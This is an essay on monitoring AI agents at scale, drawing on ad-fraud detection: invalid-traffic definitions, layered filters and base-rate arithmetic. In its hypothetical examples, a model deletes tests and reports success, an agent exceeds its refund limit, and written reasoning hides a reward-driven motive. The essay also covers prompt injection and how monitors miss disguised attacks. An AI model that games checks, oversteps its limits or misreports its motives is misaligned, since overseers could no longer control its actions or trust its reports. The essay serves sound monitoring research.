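# What two decades of ad fraud detection teach about monitoring AI agents at scale

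## How ad fraud makes money, and what it has in common with watching AI agents

Ad fraud means faking views, clicks and other responses to online ads, usually by someone who earns money from them. The best-known form is click fraud, which means clicking on paid ads to earn money dishonestly or to harm an advertiser. Advertising companies have tried to separate these clicks from real ones since the early 2000s. They use the broader term "invalid traffic" for all activity that should not count in advertising measurement, whether or not anyone meant to deceive.

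Companies that build or use AI agents now face a similar job. An AI agent uses an AI model to carry out tasks by taking actions, such as browsing, running code or sending messages, with little step-by-step human direction. There are too many agents for people to check each one by hand, and some misbehave. Companies therefore use a monitor for the first check, meaning any automated system that reviews agent activity and flags some of it for blocking or human review.

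Monitoring AI agents differs from detecting ad fraud in at least two ways. An ad network has to judge a click from the traces it leaves, whereas the company running an AI model can often read the agent's instructions and everything it did. Click fraud is also nearly always committed for money, while a model's misbehavior may have nothing to do with money.

### The path of an advertising payment

Advertisers usually pay an ad network, a company that places ads on many websites, instead of dealing with each site directly. The network passes part of the money to the site's owner, called the publisher. Google built a large network of this kind in the early 2000s. *The Lane’s Gifts v. Google Report*, Tuzhilin's expert review of the company's click-fraud defences for a lawsuit, gives the example of an accounting firm that wants to reach people searching for "tax return". The firm offers up to $10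 for each click and sets a budget of $100 a day. It pays the lowest price that keeps its ad in the same position on the page, which is usually less than $10.

Suppose the price is $6 and the ad appears on a blog about personal finance. When a reader clicks, the firm's site opens and the network takes $6 from the firm's budget. Google did not disclose how it divided such sums, but if the blogger's share were two thirds, the blogger would receive $4 and Google would keep $2. If the blogger clicks on the ad himself, the firm still pays $6 and he still receives $4, but the firm has gained no potential customer. Google also keeps its $2, unless it recognises the click as invalid and credits the firm.

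Advertisers also commonly pay per thousand views. At $5 per thousand, one view costs half a cent, and on the same split the blogger would need 1,200 fake views to make the $4 that one fake click brings in. Faking views is profitable only in bulk, but it is simpler than faking clicks because a program only has to load the page. Advertisers can also pay per action, owing nothing until the visitor does something such as buy a product or fill in a form. Some analysts thought this would make fraud harder, but Tuzhilin pointed out that a cheat can also put goods in a shopping cart, with no plan to buy them, to confuse the detector.

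Many ads now reach publishers through an ad exchange, which auctions each ad space while the page loads. Several firms may stand between the advertiser and the publisher, each taking a cut, and the advertiser may know the site only from the seller's description. This allows a fraudster to fake the page as well as the visitor.

### Who fakes clicks, and why they use botnets

The blogger has the simpler of the two classic motives, which is a publisher inflating its own income. The other is an advertiser using up a competitor's budget. If a rival of the accounting firm clicks on the firm's ad seventeen times at $6, the $100 budget is gone and the ad disappears until the next day. Google softened this by spreading a budget over the day in short bursts, but such clicks still drain it. The rival isn't paid for the clicks but gains in the auction, where Google ranked ads by multiplying the price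 offered per click by a quality score. With one competitor gone, the rival's ad moves up the page and may also cost less per click.

Tuzhilin judged greedy publishers a more serious problem for Google than hostile advertisers. The publishers accounted for a larger percentage of invalid clicks in their part of the business than the advertisers did in theirs, although he could not tell which group produced more in total. Most of the trouble came from small publishers who had signed up through a self-service page. Large, well-known sites such as the *New York Times* produced very little, and that usually came from technical faults.

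A publisher who clicks on his own ads all day from one computer is easy to catch, because all the clicks share an internet address. To earn real money, he needs clicks that appear to come from many people. He can get them from a botnet, a large set of hijacked devices controlled together, typically through malicious software that receives commands from a central server. On command, each device loads a few pages out of sight and clicks on an ad or two. The clicks come from thousands of ordinary homes, through real browsers that may carry real people's browsing history, and no single device does enough to stand out. The devices' owners lose only a little electricity and bandwidth, so they may never notice. The botnet's operator can also sell the visits to publishers who want more traffic and do not ask where it comes from.

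### How many agents there are

Consumer agents reached a mass audience in the autumn of 2026. On September 8, Meta launched Muse in the United States. This personal agent runs its own browser and can fill in forms, book travel and make payments. Within a month and a half, more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Meta says about a quarter of them use Muse on any given day (Rijo, 2026, *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town*), which is roughly 2.5 million people. Some weeks after the launch, more than 3 million people were giving it at least one prompt a week, according to internal data reported in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*.

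OpenAI followed on September 29 with Dots, which *Introducing dots* calls "always-on agents", and opened them to Plus subscribers worldwide on December 2. *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* suggests tasks such as watching apartment listings across several websites and, with the user's approval, starting a refund request when a television the user bought drops in price.

Agents for work have even more users. Codex, which began as a tool for programmers, had more than 5 million weekly users in June, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). By the end of September, OpenAI was counting more than 35 million weekly users for Codex and the newer ChatGPT Work combined, according to a Chinese news report on the company's developer event, Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026).

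Agents are still rare on the open web, however. Packer (2026), in *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)*, classed 0.2% of 9.8 million visitors over 30 days as agents browsing for a person, and 44% as other bots. These numbers come from a detection service that Packer sells to a few dozen customers. Many of them probably signed up because they already had trouble with bots, so the 44% may be high. The count also leaves out agents that fetch pages without a full browser, and an agent working inside a company's own files may never visit an outside website.

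Agent traffic is growing fast. Rijo reports that on the sites protected by the security company HUMAN, agents made 2.6 times as many requests in October as in September, and Muse alone sent 59% of them. Some larger totals include other kinds of automated traffic. DataDome, another security company, counted nearly 25 billion requests from "AI agents" in the third quarter of 2026, but half of them came from two Meta crawlers, programs that collect web pages in bulk and don't carry out tasks for users. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* that browsers driven by agents made 58.2 million requests in September, up from 12.5 million in August.

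### Who can watch an agent

No one in advertising holds all the evidence about a click. Tuzhilin explained that Google sees searches and clicks across its network, but learns what a visitor did on the advertiser's site only if the advertiser shares that information. The advertiser sees every step on its own site but little of what happened before. Firms that sell fraud detection to advertisers also lack Google's data. The evidence about an AI agent is similarly split among the provider, the deployer and the website.

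The provider, the company running the model, can keep a transcript of each session. A session is everything one agent does on one task, from instruction to finish, and its transcript records the instructions, model output, actions and results. The provider can also compare sessions from many customers, much as an ad network compares clicks from many publishers. But it knows less about the setting, and an order to delete a thousand files looks the same whether or not the user had the right to delete them. Privacy agreements may also limit what the provider stores or reads, and if an organisation runs a downloaded model on its own machines, the model's developer sees none of the sessions.

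The deployer, the organisation or person using the agent, does know the context in which the agent works. An employer can check which systems an employee is allowed to use, what the agent was supposed to achieve and whether the customer database still exists afterwards. But the deployer sees only its own sessions, so it may not learn that a hundred other companies had the same problem last week.

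The website where the agent acts is in nearly the same position as an ad network looking at a click. It receives page requests, their timing, an internet address, some technical details about the browser and whatever the agent types into forms, but not the instructions behind the requests. Google Cloud's *Monitor agent traffic* describes a tool that sorts agent sessions on a website into "verified" and "suspected". An agent can verify itself by signing its requests cryptographically, and the tool can also check the browser's stated identity against the internet address. Suspected agents behave like agents, or say they are agents, without proof.

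Arkose Labs, a company that sells protection against online fraud, found that 97.7% of legitimate agent sessions included no verified identity (Lagonsin, 2026, *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says*). *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes attackers who posed as AI agents and made 414,210 visits to an online marketplace to try out stolen passwords. It also describes a real agent that passed for an ordinary desktop browser elsewhere.

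### Four sources of trouble

A dishonest user who gives an agent a bad task, such as testing stolen passwords, is the closest parallel to a publisher who fakes clicks. The agent does what the user wants, and the evidence may be explicit in the transcript unless the user disguises the purpose or splits the job across many sessions.

The user may also be innocent. In a technique known as prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in a web page or email so that the agent will read them and treat them as orders. The user is then much like someone whose home computer has joined a botnet. A transcript can help because it may show the hidden text the agent read and how its behaviour changed afterwards.

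Sometimes the model itself misbehaves, even though the user is honest and there is no intruder. Asked to make a program pass its tests, it might delete the tests and report success. Ad fraud has no good parallel. When a hijacked browser clicks on an ad, somebody programmed it to, and investigators can look for that person.

Finally, acts that are harmless one at a time can do harm in bulk. If a million agents each checked a small site's apartment listings every few minutes, they could bring it down, yet no transcript would contain anything wrong. The site's operators would notice the load, and a provider could find the pattern by counting across sessions. Advertising companies have long dealt with this kind of traffic, which is one reason their definition of invalid traffic does not require intent. A single click is harder to judge because its validity often depends on intent, which nobody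 can see.

### Counting a monitor's mistakes

Four measures describe how well a detector works, both in advertising and for AI agents. In an invented example, a monitor reviews 10,000 sessions, of which 100 are actually bad.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bad sessions | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Good sessions | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all events that are bad, here 100 out of 10,000, or 1%. Recall is the share of bad events that the detector flags, 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of good events that it flags, 198 out of 9,900, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged events that are bad, 80 out of 278, or about 29%.

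People easily confuse the false-positive rate with precision. An honest user cares about the false-positive rate and would find this monitor tolerable, since it flags 2 in 100 good sessions. A reviewer who opens the flagged sessions cares about precision, and finds nothing wrong in seven out of ten. Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of all sessions that are bad, so the same monitor can have high precision in one deployment and low precision in another.

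All four measures change with the unit of counting. HUMAN found that 1.9% of agent *requests* reached a checkout page, while Microsoft's analytics service Clarity found that 25% of agent *sessions* did (cited in Packer). The two companies watched different sites in different months, but much of the gap probably comes from the unit, because one session can make dozens of requests and only a few of them need to reach the checkout. A monitor that scores single requests could therefore report a very different base rate from one that scores whole sessions for the same agents.

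### Three questions to ask of any method

Whether a technique from ad fraud detection will work for monitoring AI agents depends on what signal it needs, who is trying to defeat it, and what people can do once it detects something.

Fraud detection methods were developed with limited evidence: addresses, timing, browser details and sometimes a purchase. Websites monitoring agents have little more, so methods built for clicks may suit them fairly directly. Agent providers can often also use transcripts, which show what the user asked for and what the agent did, so methods that rely on addresses and timing may be a weaker choice for them.

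Ad fraudsters have costs to cover, so if fake clicks stop making money, they will probably give up or move to an easier target. A detector can therefore succeed just by making fraud expensive. The same reasoning applies to many dishonest users and to outsiders who plant instructions for gain, but it does not obviously apply to a model, which has no income to lose. A fraudster is certainly trying to avoid detection, but we would need separate evidence to conclude that a misbehaving model is trying to avoid the monitor. Harm in bulk may involve no opponent at all.

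An ad network can find a fake click days later and still credit the advertiser and withhold the publisher's share. A provider can stop an AI agent's session, and a website can block its requests, but by then the agent may already have sent an email or deleted files.

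## What counts as misbehaviour when intent cannot be seen

Anyone building a monitor first has to decide what it should flag. For clicks, the obvious answer depends on intent: a click is bad if whoever made it wanted to cost an advertiser money and had no interest in the ad. Google's early definitions also relied on intent. One covered clicks made through "prohibited means" and intended to inflate the count. Another covered clicks whose only purpose was to create a charge, with no possibility of a conversion (a sale or other result the advertiser wants).

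Tuzhilin, who wrote his 2006 report as part of the lawsuit's settlement, concluded that nobody could turn these definitions into a procedure that sorts every click correctly.

### Why intent could not become a procedure

Some clicks are easy to judge. If the visitor goes on to buy something, the click was valid. If a publisher clicks on an ad on his own site, the click is invalid whatever his intent, because Google's terms forbid it.

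Suppose a woman clicks on an accounting firm's ad, looks at the prices, leaves, and soon comes back through the same ad. She remembers the page well enough that she doesn't need to see it again, and she doesn't care that the firm pays twice. Tuzhilin used a case like this to show that whether the second click is valid could depend on "deep psychological processes", which Google would somehow have to express as rules in software even though the log contains only the two clicks.

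Nobody could therefore measure the true rate of invalid clicks, and Tuzhilin called the figures in the business press "guesstimates at best". Google also had to build its detectors without a workable definition of an invalid click.

Google relied on operational definitions of invalid clicks rather than a conceptual one. A conceptual definition explains what an invalid click is, while an operational definition gives a procedure and counts every click it picks out as invalid. Google mostly used two kinds of procedure. One looks for departures from normal behaviour, such as a person who clicks on an ad 100 times a week when the average is four. The other applies rules written by experts, which classify a click as invalid if certain conditions hold. Google made only minor use of statistical models trained on past clicks, because these need many examples already known to be good or bad.

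An operational definition can never be wrong if it is the only definition we have. Perhaps the person with 100 clicks is a nervous taxpayer who keeps checking the firm's opening hours. If "invalid" just means "far above the average", flagging him is not an error, and the detector's false-positive rate is zero by construction. We can call it an error only if we have some idea of invalidity that doesn't come from the detector. Tuzhilin therefore wanted experts to check each rule against the conceptual definition by asking whether someone could produce such a click by permitted means and whether it could lead to a sale.

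### The double click

The rule for double clicks passes this check for only part of its range. Suppose a reader clicks on the accounting firm's ad, at $6 a click, and then clicks on it again.

If a second click on an ad comes a quarter of a second after the first, it is invalid. The reader has had no time to see the advertiser's page, so the extra click can't make him more likely to become a customer. He may be double-clicking out of habit, since older versions of Windows often required it.

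If it comes ten seconds later, it may well be valid. The reader could have looked at the page, pressed the Back button, considered another firm and returned.

Tuzhilin suggested treating the second of two clicks on an ad as invalid if the gap between them was "small", for example less than a second, but he also asked why the line should not fall at half a second or at 1.1 seconds. An impatient reader with a slow connection might click again after 1.2 seconds, before the page has appeared. A one-second rule would count that click as valid, though it is as useless to the advertiser as one made from habit after a quarter of a second.

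Google once charged advertisers for the second click of a double-click and later stopped. Its help page for advertisers, *Invalid clicks*, still gives that second click as an example of one that provides no value.

The rule works when the second click comes a quarter of a second after the first, because intent makes no difference at that speed. Whether the person double-clicks from habit or wants the firm to pay $12, the second click cannot help the firm, and Google can recognise it by its timing. When the gap is ten seconds, the click's value depends on what the person was doing in between, and a cheat who knows the rule can evade it by waiting.

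### Invalid clicks and fraudulent clicks

Tuzhilin called a click invalid if someone or something generated it artificially, with no possibility of a conversion. He called it fraudulent if there was also malicious intent to hurt the advertiser or somebody else. Every fraudulent click is therefore invalid, but some invalid clicks are not fraudulent, such as the second click when someone double-clicks an ad out of habit from using Windows, or the extra click recorded when a software fault counts one click twice.

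Sometimes the person with malicious intent is not the one who clicks. A publisher can arrange a page so that readers click an ad while trying to do something else. Each click looks like an ordinary accident, but the publisher intended it.

The Media Rating Council, a US body that accredits companies for measuring audiences and advertising, also avoids the word "fraud". Its *MRC IVT Requirements and Processes for Pre-Bid* (2025) explains that fraud is a legal term and implies an intent that "cannot always be discerned". Avoiding the word also lets an ad network leave a click off the bill without accusing anyone, and keep the accusation for cases where it has better evidence.

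### General and sophisticated invalid traffic

The Media Rating Council's *Invalid Traffic Detection and Filtration Standards Addendum* (2020) divides invalid traffic into two categories.

General invalid traffic is traffic that a company can identify by routine means, such as checking a list or a value. It includes visits from data centres known to be consistent sources of invalid traffic, visits from crawlers on an industry list, and ads delivered into a space of one pixel by one pixel. It also includes pages that a browser loaded in advance but the user never opened.

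Identifying sophisticated invalid traffic takes advanced analysis, several sources of evidence or a good deal of human work. Examples include visits from hijacked home computers, organised groups of people paid to click, ads stacked so that only one is visible, bots that pose as people, and sites that pass themselves off as more valuable ones.

The categories grade traffic by how hard it is to identify, which has little to do with how much harm it does. In its 2025 document, the Council discussed the HTTP Archive bot, which falls in the general category because it announces itself and has been on the industry's list since 2013. URLScan.io's bot does not announce itself and is not on the list, so finding it may take sophisticated methods. The Council thought neither bot was likely to be seeking advertising money.

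The Council expects some items to move from the sophisticated category to the general one as lists and criteria improve. Suppose analysts spend a month proving that a group of servers sends only fake visits. Once the servers' addresses are on a shared list, any measurement company can filter them immediately, although the traffic hasn't changed. The category matters because every accredited digital measurement company must apply the general checks, while sophisticated detection is encouraged but optional. The Council says it will announce such moves and give companies a set period to adopt them.

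Providers of AI agents could use a similar division. An analyst might need days to find the hidden text behind a new prompt injection, but afterwards every provider could search for the same words. Providers would need a separate scale for harm, because an agent that wipes a customer database with a standard command is easy to detect but does great damage.

### When an agent clicks on an ad

AI agents make it harder to assume that a non-human visitor is invalid, as was natural with crawlers and botnets. Suppose a user asks an agent to find running shoes for under $100. The agent opens a sponsored result, and the shop pays for the click. The agent then compares the shoes with two other pairs and puts one pair in the cart for the user to approve.

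The agent's click would have been valid under Google's early definitions, because nobody wanted to waste the shop's money and there was a real chance of a sale. The current wording is harder to apply. *How we’re using AI in new ways to fight invalid traffic* (Bjorke, 2025) describes invalid traffic as activity that "doesn’t come from a real person with genuine interest". Here a real person is genuinely interested, but the agent made the click. Google's help page refers to "genuine user interest", which the user does have, but its examples include clicks by robots "or other deceptive software". The word "other" suggests that Google had deceptive robots in mind, and an agent that openly identifies itself isn't deceptive.

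Google now has an agent that faces the same assumption. *Google lists six ways sites still block its AI agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that website firewalls sometimes block the agent even after the site has decided to let it in, and that a request to add an item to a shopping cart can trigger the block.

Ad measurement companies mostly still treat such clicks as invalid. HUMAN, which the Council accredits, puts agents that declare themselves, including those of every major provider, in the general category. It puts undeclared or deceptive automation in the sophisticated category (Azad and Waters, 2026, *Seeing Beyond the Headlines*). DoubleVerify, another measurement company, says that AI bots that click on ads are not necessarily fraudulent, but that advertisers should still remove them from their campaign figures.

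This makes sense for ads sold by the view. An advertiser who pays $5 per thousand views is paying for human attention, and an agent that loads the page supplies none. It makes less sense for the shoe shop, which pays for a chance to sell shoes. If the ad network discards the agent's click and the user then approves the purchase, the shop gets a customer for free and the publisher gets nothing.

Agents may still be worth less per click. Suppose a person opens three sponsored results before buying one pair of shoes, while an agent opens ten because the extra clicks take the user no effort. At $2 a click, the shops together pay $6 for the person's purchase and $20 for the agent's. They would have good reason to offer less for agents' clicks, but to do that they need those clicks counted separately, not just included in a total for all invalid traffic.

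The ad industry has not settled this question. The Media Rating Council's *MRC Guidance on Existing Standards for AI Use in Media Measurement* (2026) lists "human-involved" exposure of agents to ads among its "grey-areas". The Council plans to publish a first draft of its AI standards for comment in the first quarter of 2027 and a second part by mid-year. The topics include invalid traffic, according to Rijo (2026), *Media Rating Council sets Q1 2027 draft for first AI measurement standards*.

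The IAB Tech Lab, which writes technical standards for online advertising, has addressed the related question of which automated visitors a site should admit. In May 2026 it released draft guidance that sets out the options and their trade-offs, according to PPC Land (2026). The guidance leaves site owners to choose the kind of access that suits their business, according to MediaPost's *IAB Opens AI Bot Guidance For New Web Rules*. Hillary Slattery of the Tech Lab told AdExchanger that blocking every crawler also shuts out useful ones, such as those that verify who may sell a site's ad space.

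PPC Land reports that IAB Australia used this guidance to recommend that publishers restrict live AI agents on ad-funded pages and that brands admit them to product pages. Under that advice, a running magazine would restrict the shoe-buying agent and the shoe shop would admit it, even though the program and its task are the same. The agent's status therefore depends on what each page's owner permits and what the visit does for that owner.

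Besides access, people in the business disagree about advertising to agents. Caroline Giegerich, who leads work on AI at the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), the trade body behind the Tech Lab, told Digiday that some people see it as an interesting test and others as deception. *AI-shaped sales often get credited to search and direct, IAB warns* (Rijo, 2026) reports that credit for a sale under the IAB's November framework depends on who chose the product and who can prove it. In an opinion piece for AdExchanger, DoubleVerify argues that the industry needs a new term for agents acting for real people, even though its own product advice is to exclude AI bots' clicks from the figures.

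### Whether transcripts solve the problem

A provider might hope to go back to a definition based on intent, because it often has evidence that Google lacked. The argument is that an agent's transcript reveals the user's instructions and the model's reasoning, so intent should be easier to judge in agents than in clicks, where it is hidden.

The intent behind an ad click usually cannot be seen. Google could infer a good purpose when a click led to a purchase, and it could ignore purpose when a publisher broke Google's terms, but many clicks fit neither case.

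The premise about transcripts is weaker, because instructions show what a user asked for, which is often enough, but may not show why. Suppose the accounting firm's rival tells an agent to open the ads of all local accountants and compare their prices. A person looking for an accountant could give the same instruction. The firm pays for a click in both cases, and the rival's motive is as hidden as it was when he clicked the ad himself.

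The model's reasoning is the text it writes while working out what to do. This text can be very informative, but it is written by the model being monitored and may not include everything that led to the action.

In a hypothetical shop, an AI agent answers customers' emails and is allowed to refund up to $50 without asking a manager. One morning, it refunds $200.

The transcript may be missing, perhaps because the shop runs a downloaded model and keeps no record, leaving only a payment. Ad measurement companies have a rule for this situation. *2024 IVT Interim Updates* (Ivie, Oliveri and Pinelli, 2024) sets out the Council's requirement that companies report traffic as unknown when they lack the information to judge it, rather than assume it is valid or invalid. Companies must also disclose their decision rate, the share of traffic on which they had enough information to decide.

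If a monitor has transcripts for 6,000 of 10,000 sessions and finds 60 bad ones, its decision rate is 60%, and 1% of the sessions it could judge were bad. Reporting 60 out of 10,000, or 0.6%, would count the 4,000 sessions without transcripts as good. Those sessions could easily be worse than average, because people with something to hide have a reason to turn recording off. The Council says companies that look for sophisticated invalid traffic should try to tell real privacy limits from evasion, and should consider counting proven evasion as invalid.

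**An outsider may have hijacked the agent.** Suppose the customer's email contained a prompt injection ordering a $200 refund. The transcript may reveal the attack, but it would then show the intent of a criminal and of an innocent shop owner, along with a model that treated the email as an instruction, and it is not obvious which of these should determine how the session is classified. The Council's rule for infected computers avoids this problem by requiring measurement companies to exclude the invalid traffic but try to preserve the owner's valid activity on the same machine. Similarly, the shop can reverse the $200 refund without treating the agent's other forty refunds that day as fraudulent.

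**The agent may be over-eager.** The parcel really was lost, the customer was upset, and the agent wrote that a full refund would put things right. Its good intent is about as visible as intent can be, but it still spent $150 more than it was allowed to. A monitor that looked only for bad intentions would pass the session. An agent can also mean well but be mistaken about the facts. In security tests that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, Claude models broke into real systems after testers told them they were in a simulation.

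An agent's written reasoning may leave out its real motive. Suppose training rewarded the agent for closing conversations quickly, and a large refund closes them fastest. The agent writes that the customer deserves the money because the parcel was late. That explanation is true, and a reviewer would find it sensible, but the agent would have paid just as readily if the parcel had been on time. The written reason may have little to do with what produced the refund, even if the agent isn't lying in the way a person lies.

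The argument is partly right. Transcripts make many users' aims easier to judge, and they can reveal a hijacking that a click log would not show. They are much less reliable as evidence of the model's own motives, and a provider that relies on them will miss misbehaviour that the model explains plausibly.

### Permission, action and effect

In all four versions, the shop can say that the agent refunded $200, that its limit was $50, and that the shop lost $200. A usable definition of misbehaviour should start from what the agent did, whether it had permission, and what happened as a result. A payment company that knows the limit can see that the refund exceeded it, even without a transcript.

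A user may let an agent buy shoes from a website that forbids agents, so a monitor should record whose permission the agent lacked. Limits will also be somewhat arbitrary. If a shop limits refunds to $50, a $51 refund is hardly worse than a $49 one, just as little changes between 0.9 and 1.1 seconds after a click, and an agent could get round the limit with four refunds of $50. But the shop can choose its limit in advance, and anyone can check whether the agent kept to it.

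No shop can list everything an agent may do. An instruction to answer emails, for example, doesn't specify whether the agent may offer a discount. Monitoring effects covers some of these gaps, because a monitor can refer any large or irreversible change to a person even if no rule forbids it. Effects also matter when each action is permitted, as with the million agents checking apartment listings.

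Intent matters when the shop decides what to do next. After a hijacking, the shop should block the sender and stop the agent from taking orders from emails. An over-eager agent may only need a clearer limit, and if the customer was owed the money, the shop might let the refund stand. If the agent pays people to end conversations, the shop has a larger problem, because the same motive could affect refunds under $50 that no rule would flag.

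To find out, the shop should look beyond the agent's explanations. It could compare refunds in long and short conversations about similar complaints, or send the agent test emails from customers who clearly aren't owed a refund but would end the conversation if they got one. If the agent refunds them anyway, that is better evidence of its motive than anything it wrote about the lost parcel.

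## Screening in layers, and why rare misbehaviour swamps reviewers with false alarms

An ad network must judge clicks about as fast as they arrive, or the queue keeps growing. In 2006 Google had roughly a dozen engineers and two dozen investigators working on invalid clicks, so it ran quick checks on every click and kept the slower ones for clicks that still looked suspicious. Providers of AI agents now screen in a similar way, but serious misbehaviour by agents may be much rarer than click fraud. When misbehaviour is very rare, even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms.

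### Google's sequence in 2006

According to Tuzhilin, Google first discarded test clicks by its own employees, which it recognised by their internet address, and clicks with unreadable log entries. Leaving them in would have distorted the statistics on how the filters performed.

The other clicks went through online filters, programs that decide soon after a click whether the advertiser should pay for it. The double-click rule is one of them. Every filter checked every click, and Google removed the invalid clicks at the end. The filters had a fixed order, and Google credited each invalid click to the first one that had caught it. The first few filters caught the vast majority of invalid clicks.

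Slower programs then looked for what the filters had missed. They had no deadline, so they could use more information and look back over a longer period. Some of them sent alerts to investigators. Google could make these alerts more sensitive than the filters, because an alert did not cancel any charge by itself. Another program watched publishers. It closed an account if the evidence was strong, sent a warning if it was weaker, and otherwise passed the case to a person.

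The investigators took cases from these programs and from advertisers' complaints, and looked for unusual clicking and browsing. If they couldn't settle a complaint, Google credited the advertiser for the doubtful clicks.

Suppose the personal finance blogger clicks on the accounting firm's ad once a day, each time from a different café. Each click passes the filters, because one click from a new IP address looks ordinary. After a month, an alert could show that his blog produces three times as many clicks per reader as similar blogs, and an investigator could check his account before Google paid him.

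Google's engineers also used these late catches to improve the filters. They asked why the filters had missed a click, then changed a threshold, added a condition, wrote a new filter or removed one that did little. Some misses were too hard to express as a condition. Google started with three filters in February 2002 and added none for about a year and a half, but by 2006 it had so many that new ones added little. Earlier filters already caught 97% to 98% of the clicks that one recent filter flagged. Tuzhilin took this as a sign that the system worked, but it could also mean that the new filter tested for much the same things as the old ones.

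### Rules, norms and learned examples

Most of Google's filters applied rules, some of which checked for unusual behaviour. An AI provider could write a similar rule that flags any command to delete a customer database. Such a rule is fast and easy to explain, but it catches only what its author thought of, so it would miss an agent that deleted the records one at a time.

Anomaly-based detection flags large departures from the norm, so it can find abuses that nobody has described in advance. But the norm comes from past behaviour, which a patient cheat can influence. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, warned that an attacker may teach software that looks for break-ins on computer networks to treat his activity as ordinary. Similarly, a publisher who adds two more fake clicks each week will, after a year, have a high average and no sudden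 jump.

A classifier learns from past events labelled good or bad, and it can fail on events unlike those examples. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers trained to spot users asking Google's Gemini model for help with cyberattacks. These classifiers were probes, small programs that work on the numbers a language model computes internally while it processes a prompt. The simplest probe, trained only on short prompts, missed 14% of short attack requests and 99% of similar requests placed in long prompts containing whole collections of computer code. A better design, also trained on short prompts, missed 3% of the attack requests in long prompts.

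Tuzhilin thought Google could find enough reliably labelled clicks to make more use of classifiers, but Google's team disagreed. Microsoft relied more on data mining. *Click Fraud Detection* (Brendan Kitts and colleagues, 2015) describes five years of data mining at adCenter, Microsoft's search advertising platform, where the system scored roughly a billion events an hour. At that volume, even with a false-positive rate of one in a million, the system would discard about a thousand good events an hour. An ad network can tolerate that because nobody has to review the discarded events and it loses only a little revenue on each.

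### Why simple filters worked

Most of Google's filters were very simple, but indirect evidence suggested that they performed reasonably well. Their simplicity had first made Tuzhilin think the company had done a poor job, and he was sure they would miss complicated attacks. He thought they worked reasonably well because most attacks were also simple, a few of the filters were more complex, and a click that got past one simple filter might be caught by another.

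Tuzhilin also proposed that invalid clicks have a "long tail", in which a few kinds of activity produce most of the clicks and a great many rare kinds produce the rest. He suggested that the frequencies of these kinds follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common occurs half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. Simple filters would then catch the common kinds and miss the rare ones. He called this a working hypothesis and had no data from Google to support it.

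Under Zipf's law, the less common kinds of invalid activity still add up to a large share of the total. If there are 1,000 kinds and the most common produces 1,000 clicks a day, all of them together produce about 7,500. The ten most common kinds account for 39% of those clicks, and the hundred most common for 69%. Google's handful of filters could therefore catch most invalid clicks only if each filter covered many kinds, or if the real distribution were steeper than Tuzhilin supposed. The first is plausible, since a double-click rule catches repeat clicks caused by habit, impatience or crude clicking programs.

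Monitors for AI misuse also do better on simple attacks. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests missed 9% of plain attack requests, but 42% of those that a language model had rewritten as part of a story. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much more expensive monitor, missed 9% of the plain requests and 21% of the rewritten ones. Tuzhilin expected sophisticated attacks to stay rare because they took ingenuity. That reason is weaker now that a language model can disguise an attack, so providers shouldn't count on sophisticated attacks staying rare.

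### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose a provider runs 10 million agent sessions a day, and 1 in 100,000 is bad, for a total of 100. Its monitor catches 99% of bad sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of good ones, which would be excellent for most purposes. Each day it flags 99 bad sessions and about 10,000 good ones, so only about 1 in 100 flagged sessions is bad.

Now the provider adds a second monitor, which checks only the flagged sessions. It has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and its mistakes are independent of the first monitor's. About 94 bad sessions and 100 good ones remain flagged, so nearly half the alarms are real.

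| Share of sessions that are bad | Monitors | Bad sessions flagged | Good sessions flagged | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 94 | 100 | 48% |
| 1 in 10 | 1 | 990,000 | 9,000 | 99% |

If a reviewer needs ten minutes per session, the first monitor alone creates work for about 210 people working eight-hour days. Adding the second monitor reduces that to four people, but the provider misses five more bad sessions.

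The last row shows the first monitor at a base rate of 10%, which a badly affected ad network might have. Its precision is 99%, so the network could discard everything it flags without further review. A detector that has worked well for an ad company for years could therefore be almost useless for finding rare misbehaviour by agents.

If *b* is the base rate, *R* the recall and *F* the false-positive rate, then

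precision = *bR* / (*bR* + (1 − *b*)*F*).

When bad sessions are rare, half the alarms are real only if the false-positive rate (*F*) is about as small as the share of sessions that are bad (*b*) multiplied by recall (*R*). If one session in 100,000 is bad, a provider would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000. Better recall can't make up for a much higher false-positive rate, because recall can't exceed 100%.

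Axelsson made this argument for intrusion detection. He imagined a small computer network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two break-ins, each leaving traces in ten records. Even if a detector flagged all 20 records, only about 2% of its alarms would be real at a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, two thirds would be real, and reducing recall from 100% to 70% would lower that share only to 58%.

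*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) argues that researchers still lack a clear idea of how low a false alarm rate must be. Yang and colleagues, cited in *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), counted between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day at a real security centre, and only 0.01% were true attacks, or roughly 2 to 13 a day. Another 27% were attempted attacks that failed. In 49%, the rule had correctly matched an activity that had a legitimate business reason. AI agents will probably produce many alarms of this last kind, because a drastic command may be what the user wanted.

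### What false alarms do to reviewers

Axelsson believed that a security officer who got mostly false alarms would soon ignore them all, even if there were few enough to investigate. He had no experiments from computer security, so he relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. Those studies suggested that most people would lose faith in a device well before half its alarms were false.

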